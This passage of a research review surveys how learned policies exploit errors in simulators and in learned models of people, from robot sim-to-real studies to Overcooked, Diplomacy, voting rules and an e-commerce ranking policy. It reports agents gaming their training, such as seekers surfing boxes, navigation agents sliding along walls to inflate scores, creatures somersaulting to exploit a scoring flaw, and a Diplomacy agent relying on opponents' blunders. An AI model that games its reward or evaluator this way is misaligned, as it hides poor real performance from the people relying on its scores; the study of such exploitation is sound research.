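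Jakobi and colleagues built a simulator of the Khepera more carefully. They measured how its sensors and wheels responded, fitted equations to the measurements, and recorded how much the readings varied. They then evolved controllers to avoid obstacles or to find a lamp, with the simulated noise at zero, at the measured level or at twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all, and then loaded the controllers onto the robot. The robot always behaved somewhat as it had in simulation, and the match was very good when the simulated noise was at the measured level. They judged the resemblance by eye, so the result is less precise than later ones.

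If a simulated sensor always gives the same reading 3 cm from a wall, a controller can rely on that exact reading to time its turn, then crash when a real sensor reads slightly lower. Adding noise to the simulation makes such tricks unreliable there too, as it did for Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, but Jakobi and colleagues could measure how much noise was realistic.

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent errors, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that groups of real sensors often err together. A controller that averages eight readings can cancel independent errors, but not an error that all eight share. Adding shared noise to the simulator improved transfer.

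### Tricks that depend on wrong physics

Agents trained with more computing power found stranger errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI researchers had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to use these objects to change their surroundings. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get into the hiders' shelter. Later, the seekers used a ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" it across the floor to the shelter. A person couldn't move a real box this way, because someone standing on it has nothing to push against. The game had no physical version, so nobody could measure how much relying on the trick would have hurt the seekers' performance outside the simulator.

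Some famous tricks of simulated agents do not exploit errors in the simulated physics. For example, an evolutionary program meant to produce walking creatures produced tall ones that fell over and somersaulted. A real tower would also fall over, so the physics was not at fault. The flaw was in how the program scored movement, which makes this closer to reward hacking than to model exploitation.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

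In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how far errors in a simulator distort its ranking of policies. They used Habitat, a simulator in which an agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings. Habitat had been used for a public competition in 2019. The agent has to reach a point given as a distance and direction. At each step it moves 25 cm forward, turns by 30 degrees or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal.

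Kadian and colleagues trained nine navigation policies in simulation, varying the sensors and the training settings. They ran each policy on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room with cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, so every real run had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. Each policy had 45 runs in the real room and 45 in simulation (three repeats of five routes in each of three layouts), for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

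In the Habitat simulator, an agent that walks into a wall at an angle slides along it, but a physical LoCoBot robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Agents trained in Habitat learned to press against obstacles and slide around them.

Sliding also inflated the agents' path-efficiency scores. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its two end points, even where that line passed through a wall. An agent that slid around a corner was therefore scored as if it had cut straight through it.

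To summarize how well the simulator predicts reality, Kadian and colleagues use a correlation coefficient. For each policy i, let sᵢ be its average score in the simulator and rᵢ its average score on the robot, and let s̄ and r̄ be the averages over all nine policies:

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ÷ √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

The result is 1 if the nine points lie on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if simulated and real scores have no linear relation. A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount still gets 1, which is reasonable because its scores would lead to the same choice of policy as the real ones.

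With settings much like the competition's, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated run, while their success on the robot varied widely. For path efficiency the correlation was 0.603, and nine of the 36 possible pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot. Under the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, one true reversal makes a simulator exploitable, though some of the nine could be due to chance.

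Kadian and colleagues then retuned the simulator used for testing, leaving the policies and the real results unchanged. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of motor noise. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no noise, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, with five reversed pairs. They suspect that zero noise did best because their noise model, which came from other researchers' measurements, did not match conditions in the room. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the 3D scan also lowered the correlation by 23%.

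These figures probably overstate how well the retuned simulator predicts real performance. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and room they used to measure the correlation, so the optimizer's curse applies to the correlation itself. Even without that problem, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 across nine policies runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The case for switching off sliding is stronger than these numbers alone would make it, because real robots do not slide this way. A follow-up, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), kept sliding off.

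Kadian and colleagues say that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously on a robot. Their own results are milder. Averaging their path-efficiency scores by how each policy was trained gives:

| Trained with | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on (3 policies) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sliding off (6 policies) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

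The simulator with sliding overrated the policies trained in it by 0.16, twice as much as it overrated the others, which is what one would expect if those policies were exploiting it. But they did no worse than the others on the robot. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so the table does not isolate the effect of sliding. Still, the results suggest that the exploit harmed the simulator's forecasts more than it harmed the policies.

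### When simpler physics transfers better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to test whether more realistic physics would solve Habitat's problem. Once a second, their policies take in a depth image and output how fast the body should move and turn. In the detailed version of the simulator, a controller converts this command into forces at the leg joints, and a physics engine calculates the result 240 times a second. The simple version has no leg physics and moves the body directly to where the command would take it, unless something is in the way.

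Three trained policies of each kind each ran five routes through a furnished office lobby, for a total of 15 real-world runs per kind. iGibson, a second simulator, uses the same physics engine as Habitat but runs much more slowly.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Commands per real run | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
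| Leg physics, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 77 | 13 |
| No leg physics, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The simple simulator is much faster, so policies trained in it could learn from about ten times as many steps. The policies trained with leg physics also learned to command low speeds, because the simulated controller becomes unstable at high speed. On the real robot, these policies often got stuck near obstacles.

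Comparing the two simulators supports the second reason. For another four-legged robot, the A1, a policy trained with Habitat's leg physics succeeded 49.8% of the time in Habitat but only 22.3% of the time with iGibson's leg physics. But the experiments do not show how much each reason contributed. The policies trained with leg physics did better on the real robot than in iGibson, so inflated simulation results cannot explain their failures there. They may have had too little training.

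A little real data improved the simple simulator further. Truong and colleagues measured the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds 6,000 times, then added random errors of that size during training. All 15 runs still succeeded, and path efficiency rose from 83% to 88–89%.

Leaving the legs out of the simulation worked because Spot has a good built-in controller that turns a commanded speed into steps, so the policy only had to decide where to go. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator must model contact forces in detail for tasks such as learning to walk or handling objects with fingers.

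### Many simulators instead of one

Engineers can measure the robot and set the simulator's parameters to match, which is called system identification. Some error always remains, and domain randomization deals with it by varying friction, mass, delays and other properties from one simulated episode to the next. A policy that works only at one exact value of friction then scores badly in most episodes.

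Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a policy can still overfit if it trains on too few variations. They measure this with the simulation optimization bias. Suppose the program draws n simulators at random and finds the policy with the highest average return across them:

bias = expected return of that policy in those n simulators − highest expected return that any one policy can achieve across all possible simulators

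The bias is never negative. It is a version of the optimizer's curse in which the random errors come from the choice of simulators.

For example, suppose a robot can use a firm grip, which works only on slippery objects, or a gentle grip, which works only on rough ones. Half of all objects are slippery and half are rough, so either grip succeeds half the time and the best achievable return is 0.5. A program that samples one simulator will choose the grip that works in that simulator and predict a return of 1, so the bias is 0.5. The average bias falls to 0.25 with two simulators, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred.

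Muratore and colleagues cannot calculate the bias for a real training problem, so they estimate how far a policy falls short of the best. They train a candidate policy on one set of random simulators, then train several reference policies on new sets, starting each from the candidate. They compare the candidate with each reference policy in the simulators used to train that reference. If the references do much better, the candidate has overfitted, and the program starts again with more simulators. It stops when a statistical upper limit on the shortfall is small enough. The method needs a lot of simulation because most of the training goes into policies that will not be used.

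The researchers tested the method on two laboratory devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. They ran each policy 40 times on the first device and 10 times on the second. In most cases, policies trained in randomized simulators worked on the real devices without further training, while policies trained in a single simulator did not transfer well.

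The stopping rule treats the real device as one more draw from the same distribution as the simulators, so adding simulators will not help if all of them leave out the same physical effect. In Habitat, for example, varying the motor noise while leaving sliding on would have preserved the exploit in every version of the simulator.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) is a theoretical analysis of how much worse a policy trained on randomized simulators performs than the best policy for the real environment. It assumes that the real environment belongs to the family of simulators. If that family is finite, or varies smoothly enough, the policy's total shortfall grows more slowly than the length of the episode, so its average shortfall per step shrinks as episodes get longer. A policy can achieve this if it remembers what has happened so far, because it can work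 out which version of the environment it is in and adjust.

### A robot hand with and without randomization

The clearest test of domain randomization on hardware comes from OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until it matches a target orientation, after which a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, takes more than 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets. The score is the number of targets reached in the trial.

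Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simulator, built on MuJoCo, that only approximates the real robot hand. It applies forces directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treats the fingertips as rigid. Even after calibrating the simulator against the hand, they expected policies trained in it to transfer badly. They therefore varied the simulator's physical properties during training. Masses ranged from half to one and a half times their calibrated values, and friction varied by 30% in either direction. They also added sensor noise and effects that the simulator lacks, such as delayed movements, slack in the motors, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block.

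To find out which variations mattered, the researchers trained five policies, leaving out a different group of variations each time. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand, alternating between policies in case wear changed the hand.

| Training | Median targets reached | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1–45 |
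| Without varied physics | 2 | 3.5 | 1–7 |
| Without the added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0–16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 0–6 |

In simulation, a policy trained without randomization can perform as well as one trained with it, after about 3 years of simulated practice instead of 100. On OpenAI's computers, this took 1.5 hours instead of 50. Someone choosing by simulated performance and training time would have picked the policy trained without randomization, which usually failed to reach even one target on the real robot hand.

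Randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and the physical hand but did not close it. The fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation, the highest possible score, and 13 on the hand. Each row reports only one trained policy, and results varied a great deal between trials, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 may mean little, though the difference between 13 and 0 is much harder to attribute to luck.

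The policy also did better with memory, which let it learn about the block while turning it. Without memory, it reached a median of 3.5 targets on the real hand. After five seconds of simulated handling, the policy's memory contained enough information to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. This fits the theory that randomization works best when a policy can adapt to the version it encounters.

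With a ball instead of a block, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not randomized the parameters that control rolling. If so, the policy failed on a part of the physics that was the same in every simulator. Another possible cause they mention is that a ball may be more sensitive to flaws in the hand, such as its screw holes.

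Choosing the randomization ranges by hand is laborious, and wide ranges make learning slow. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI automated this choice with automatic domain randomization, which generates harder and more varied simulators as training goes on. A policy and a vision system trained this way, only in simulation, solved a Rubik's cube on a real robot hand. Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that policies with memory learned to adapt while handling the cube. The method still varies only the properties that engineers chose to make adjustable.

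### A racing drone and its simulator's errors

Randomization prepares a policy for many possible robots. If engineers can test the actual robot, they can instead correct the simulator where it is wrong. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

The track has seven square gates and a 75-metre lap. Racing drones can exceed 100 km/h and produce forces several times their weight, so small errors in modelling air resistance or thrust can send them into a gate. Swift also has to estimate its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the estimate drifts in ways that a clean simulation would not show.

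Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator and flew it on the real track, using an external motion-capture system to guide it. During these flights they recorded the drone's true position and the readings from its own sensors. They could then calculate how far the drone's movement differed from the simulator's prediction, and how far Swift's estimate of the drone's position differed from the truth.

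Kaufmann and colleagues fitted a residual model to each kind of error, a learned model that predicts only what the simulator gets wrong and leaves the known physics in place. The errors in movement were nearly the same each time the drone did the same thing, so the correction uses the errors recorded in the most similar situations. The errors in the position estimate were more random, so they used Gaussian processes, as PILCO did, to let the simulator draw a different plausible error each time. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

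The method works well partly because the recordings came from a policy that had already learned to race in the simulator, so they covered the high speeds and tight turns that the next policy was likely to fly. A general set of flight recordings might have had little data on these manoeuvres. Sommer and Schilling's planner for picking up cubes benefited in the same way when they retrained its world model on the planner's own attempts.

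Swift raced under the same rules as the human pilots, who had a week to practise on the track:

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP international champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four involved collisions with the opponent, four involved a gate collision, and in two it was slower. It had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as hard when far ahead as when behind.

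Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is consistent with it being only about as good as its opponents. The result is still strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can transfer to a real drone, since Swift raced competitively at the limits of its hardware. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, training purely in simulation gives poor results on the real drone unless something corrects for the differences between the simulator and reality.

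The corrections also describe only one drone, its sensors and one track. Swift's vision system relies on the track looking as it did during training, so a change in the lighting can make it fail. Swift also never learned to recover from a crash, though human pilots often do.

### Video models as substitutes for real trials

The generalist robot policies now in development are harder to test than a policy that flies a drone on a fixed track. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the box", and may have to work with any object in any kitchen. Building a physics simulator for every scene is impractical and real trials are slow, so since 2025 a growing number of researchers have tested these policies in learned video models.

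Starting from a photograph of the real scene, the policy acts inside the video model, much as the Doom agent did inside its predictor. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Researchers mostly judge these models by whether they rank policies correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as a key measure, as Kadian and colleagues did with Habitat. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a second common measure, rank violation. It penalizes a model for putting two policies in the wrong order and weights the penalty by the difference between their real success rates, so the penalty for confusing two nearly equal policies is small.

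In 2025 the evidence was mixed. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its video model reproduced the robot arm's movements well and preserved the ranking of the policies, but had difficulty reproducing how objects respond to contact. *RoboScape* (2025) compared versions of one policy, saved at different stages of training, on a lifting task. Success rates in its video model had a correlation of 0.953 with those in a physics simulator, while the correlations for two other video models were low.

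Agreement with real trials has since become much closer. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight generalist policies already ranked on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. Its video model started from the same scenes, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real ones. The comparison took 100 hours on one H100 chip. Agreement improved as the number of trials grew.

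*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports similar results for six policies from the same leaderboard, each with 90 trials. The correlation was 0.983 and the average rank violation was 0.002, on a scale where 1 is the difference between always failing and always succeeding. This test was easier than the one in *RoboWorld*, where the policy had to react to generated images and errors could compound. Here, the video model received the first image and a complete sequence of the policy's actions.

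A video model can rank policies correctly and still overestimate their success rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, including putting a banana in a box and rotating a marker. Both video models it tested made the tasks look easier than they were, although one had extra training to keep long rollouts stable. The size of the error is uncertain because there were only five real trials for each policy and task.

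*DreamTrue* (2026) attributes the optimism to ordinary video models, which tend to show failed grasps as successes. It compared videos of 240 action sequences with the results in a physics simulator. For its baseline model, the fitted line implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% will appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% will appear to succeed 91% of the time, so the model overestimates the worst policies most. After training intended to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully, the average error in success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and the overall bias nearly disappeared.

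High correlations among existing policies do not show how a video model would score a policy optimized against it, because the policies in these comparisons were not trained to score well in the video model that evaluated them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an artefact in the video. Habitat's low correlation came from policies that had trained on a very large scale in the simulator that scored them, until nearly all of them looked close to perfect. If engineers start choosing or training robot policies by their scores in a video model, the search could easily find errors such as a gripper that misses an object but appears to lift it.

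## Strategies optimized against learned models of people

A model can also predict people, such as a teammate in a game or a customer in a shop. Researchers usually build one by imitation learning, in which they record what people did in many situations and train a neural network to predict their choices. A program can then treat the imitated people as part of its environment and search for the policy that earns the most reward. As with any learned model, the search may exploit errors in the imitation. Real people may also change their behaviour once they see what the program does.

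### A cooking game with a human partner

Programs that play Go learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. An agent trained this way is in effect using a model in which the other player is a copy of itself. This is fairly safe in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, even if human opponents play differently, because an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In a shared task, however, a partner's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent takes the path that earns 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner chooses differently and the team gets 1 point.

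Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and carry the soup on a dish to a counter, which earns 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with what is in front of them. For each of five kitchens, the researchers kept 12 to 17 recorded games between pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half to imitate the players. They used one model as a partner for training agents and the other in place of a real person for testing them.

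Agents trained by self-play or in a small population that practised together scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the test partner. An agent trained with the practice partner did much better with the test partner, though not as well as one trained with the test partner itself.

A planner was more sensitive to errors in the human model. With the test partner's exact policy, it did well in the two kitchens where planning was feasible. When it planned with the practice partner's policy instead, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues had made all the players deterministic to keep the search manageable, so no random move could break the loop.

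Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents, for 400 time steps per game. The agent trained with the practice partner earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. But the researchers had left out 41 games. In many of these, the participants made no effort to cook and got in the agent's way to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

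The advantage was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent kept carrying soup along a particular route even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to step aside. The imitated partners don't adapt, so tests with them understated how well the self-play agent worked with people.

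The agent trained with the practice partner had a smaller advantage in the two kitchens where the imitation was poor. Agents that trained with a competent imitation from the start often let the partner earn all the points, so in four of the kitchens Carroll and colleagues began with self-play and phased the imitation in. They warn that reinforcement learning will exploit an imitation's errors in unfamiliar situations, and suggest regularly recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the imitation on those games.

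### Does the partner have to be human-like?

Practising with an imitation of a person may have helped the agent only because the imitation is less predictable than a copy of the agent and so exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training in a population did not solve the problem, but their populations had only three members.

Later work suggests variety does help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent to cope with many conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen. In a test with 25 people in one of the original kitchens, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to score higher than an expert human partner had. The result is barely significant (p = 0.045). The paper attributes the higher score both to finding several conventions that people use and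 to coping better with departures from them.

Training with varied partners does not help if none of them wants what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and describes a player who only wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained without human data added onions anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups.

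Researchers also still test new agents with the original imitations. *BCR-DRL* (2024) does so in three of the kitchens, citing studies that found the imitations realistic there. If many groups keep the methods that score best with the same few imitations, they can end up favouring methods that exploit the imitations' errors.

### Diplomacy and the penalty for unusual moves

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. If nobody does, the players share the score in proportion to the square of their centre counts. Everyone moves at the same time, and players need allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's army.

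*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that was trained to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games and then improved by self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that self-play made the program stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate people.

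Bakhtin and colleagues used a search that stays close to human play. For each player, it looks for the strategy with the highest value of:

expected score − λ × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the strategy and an imitation of human play. For each move, the program multiplies the strategy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the imitation's, then adds up the results. D is zero if the two are identical. If the strategy always plays one move, and the imitation plays that move with probability q, D equals ln(1/q).

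The setting λ determines the size of the penalty for unusual moves. At a λ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for a move that people make one time in ten and 1.38 for a move they make one time in a million, which is more than the highest possible score of 1. At 0.0001, the penalties are 0.0002 and 0.0014, so a slightly better expected score is enough to outweigh either one. MOPO's penalty for simulated robots depends instead on how uncertain the model is.

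The program applies most of this restraint to the other players. While searching, it draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the opening turn it chooses its own move with a λ of 0.0001. It therefore nearly maximizes its own score against opponents who play like people but blunder less than a plain imitation does. Imitations tend to play worse than the people they imitate, so an agent trained against them may learn to rely on mistakes that people rarely make.

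Bakhtin and colleagues called the agent Diplodocus and trained two versions with different ranges of λ. They compared both versions with BRBot, which trained against plain imitations with no penalty on its own moves, and DORA, which learned by self-play without human data. In a 200-game tournament, each of the four agents played 50 games against six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that each game included an agent, but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among seven players would be 14.3%. The ± figures are standard errors, and the ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 people and agents with at least five games.

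| Agent | Other players during training | Score against other programs | Score against people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like, with fewer blunders | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-like, with fewer blunders | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Plain imitations | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, but here it earned slightly less than an equal share. One expert who reviewed its games noted that it repeatedly seemed to expect a neighbour not to attack.

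BRBot is the closest of the four to a planner that exploits its model freely, and it still did well against people. The Diplodocus agents scored 3 to 4 points more, but the standard error of that difference is almost 6 points. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament therefore does not show that modelling stronger opponents helped against people. Against other programs, the gap was about 10 points, which is far too large to be chance. However, five of the eight programs in that test used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

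The experts' comments give some reason to think that BRBot had learned to rely on blunders. Three experts each reviewed seven games by every agent without knowing which agent was which. One thought BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes. Another noticed that it often gave nonsensical support orders, some of which invited other players to take its own centres. All three named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, although one expert considered Diplodocus-Low very weak.

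### A sharing rule put to the vote

A policy can also set the rules under which people play. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to divide money among the players of an investment game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60%. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three receive the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10. If the fund is shared equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns more by keeping their coins and letting the others contribute.

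Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to imitate people, using data from pilot games with about 4,000 participants. Each simulated player is a small neural network with a memory that takes everyone's contributions and payouts as input and predicts how much a person would contribute next. A separate formula predicts each player's vote from their total payout divided by the coins they receive per round. If this ratio is higher by 1 under rule A than under rule B, the player votes for A with about 80% probability.

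The program then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the imitated players. It ran about five million pairs of simulated games, each comparing its current rule with the strongest hand-written rule. Koster and colleagues point out that some rules tried in training may have fallen outside the human data. To address this, they tested early versions of the rule on people and added those games to the data, much as Carroll and colleagues had recommended.

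New players then tried the finished rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted for the one they wanted to use in a final, paid round.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to each contribution | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their coins that players contribute | 54.5% of 1,744 |
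| Learned from "rational" players | Mostly to the poorer players, if there are any | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | As a trained person decides | 63.3% of 244 |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. The liberal egalitarian rule was the rival used in training and the hardest to beat. When endowments were most unequal, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote against it, which is not reliably different from a tie.

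Koster and colleagues showed what the human data added by comparing their rule with one trained in the same way on simulated "rational" players, who adjusted their contributions to raise their own earnings. When three of the four players were poorer, the rule trained on rational players paid mostly those three, apparently a good way to win a majority of the votes. In the real games, the richer player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, including the poorer players. When all four players received the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

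The human referees were 61 former players who had practised on the imitated players for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The program practised far more on the same imitated players, and its rule was more popular with real players than the referees' decisions were. If the longer training had mainly exploited errors in the imitation, the program's rule would probably have been less popular. But the referees also differed from the program in other ways, such as responding less to how much each player contributed.

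### Tax schedules learned from simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a similar experiment with taxes, but its simulated players don't imitate people. As Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design*, the players gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally, trying to maximize the product of total income and equality while the players learn to maximize their own benefit. The players found ways to avoid tax, such as moving income from one year to another.

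The researchers then tested one of the learned schedules, "Camelback", without retraining it, on Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who played the game for real money. Camelback balanced income and equality about as well as the Saez schedule, which comes from a formula in tax theory, and did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

People produced less than the simulated players because they made worse decisions and reacted more slowly. The simulation therefore overestimated production, but it was roughly right about how the two schedules compared, since Camelback was also competitive with the Saez schedule in simulation. The trial did not include a schedule learned using models that imitate people, so it does not show whether human data would have helped, as it did for Koster and colleagues. A fixed tax schedule also gives a planner fewer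 ways to exploit the simulated players than a rule that can respond to every contribution in every round.

### A search engine trained on imitated shoppers

The people in these trials knew they were taking part in an experiment, whereas *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) tested its policy on ordinary customers of Taobao, one of the largest online shops. The policy ranks the products that match a customer's search. Its action is a list of numbers that controls the ranking, and the customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The policy earns a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

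Shi and colleagues ran a random ranking policy on part of the real site and recorded about 400 million interactions. From these they trained one network to generate realistic customers with search requests and another to imitate how customers respond. They trained the second network together with an imitated search engine, so that the simulated customers would respond realistically to new rankings as well as the recorded ones. Overall, the simulated customers bought at similar rates to real customers with the same characteristics.

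A strong learning algorithm could still overfit the simulator, which was more accurate when a policy's actions resembled past ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that the numbers in most recorded actions were small, so they reduced the reward for actions with large numbers:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + ρ × excess size)

The size of an action is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and the excess is how far that size is above a threshold. In the live trial, ρ was 1 and the threshold was 0.01, so an action of size 1.01 earned half the usual reward. Shi and colleagues chose this rule because the policy that produced past data is often unavailable, which makes it impossible to measure how far a new policy departs from it. The rule is a crude form of pessimism, since a small action can still differ from every action in the data.

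On the real site, the policy trained with this limit consistently sold more than the same policy trained without it. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages it ranked, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies fitted directly to records of past purchases. Revenue rose by more than 2%. Shi and colleagues give no margins of error for the purchase rates and do not compare them with the simulator's predictions, so the amount of overfitting is unknown.

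They also tested how quickly the policy would become outdated by training it in a simulator built from one day's data, then running it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. When they repeated the test with simpler imitations, the policy was worse than random after a month. These tests were all run in simulation, so they do not show how fast the policy would have declined on the site.

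*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao for not representing individual products and for not letting the policy's actions affect what the user does in the next round. The second limitation makes the simulator less realistic, but it may also have helped the policy transfer, because errors cannot compound if one ranking does not affect the next response.

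### Conditions that may have helped

Most of these policies had few options to search through. The cooks had six actions, and the sharing rule divided a fund four ways. Diplomacy allows an enormous number of moves, but the search considered at most 30 likely ones per player. The researchers reported overfitting and had to add a limit in Virtual Taobao, where the action was a long list of numbers. Researchers now use language models to simulate users in conversations, which have no short list of possible moves.

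The tests were also short. A cooking game lasted 400 time steps, the voters had ten rounds under each rule, and a Taobao search ended when the customer bought something or left. None of the tests measured what people would do after months under the same policy. The Taobao reward, for example, counted purchases but not whether a customer came back.

In several trials, the people tested resembled those whose behaviour the researchers had recorded. Carroll and colleagues used Mechanical Turk for both the recordings and the test. Koster and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk and a similar site, Prolific, over about eight months. Shi and colleagues simulated customers of the site where they ran the trial. The decline over a month in their simulated tests suggests that even a close match may not last.

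People could do little to escape a policy they disliked. In the investment game, the richer player could stop contributing but could not take the coins elsewhere or propose another rule, and the ballot offered only two choices. Koster and colleagues excluded games in which someone dropped out. The simulated workers in the tax experiment could avoid tax only in ways the game allowed. In real politics, wealthy taxpayers can move abroad or lobby for a different law.

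No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The Diplomacy tournament also kept the players anonymous, partly so that the six people would not team up against the agent. Anonymity made it hard for them to learn an agent's habits over several games and use them against it. The expert who most wanted to cooperate with Diplodocus-Low, because its reasons for changing allies were easy to predict, added that this predictability could be exploited.

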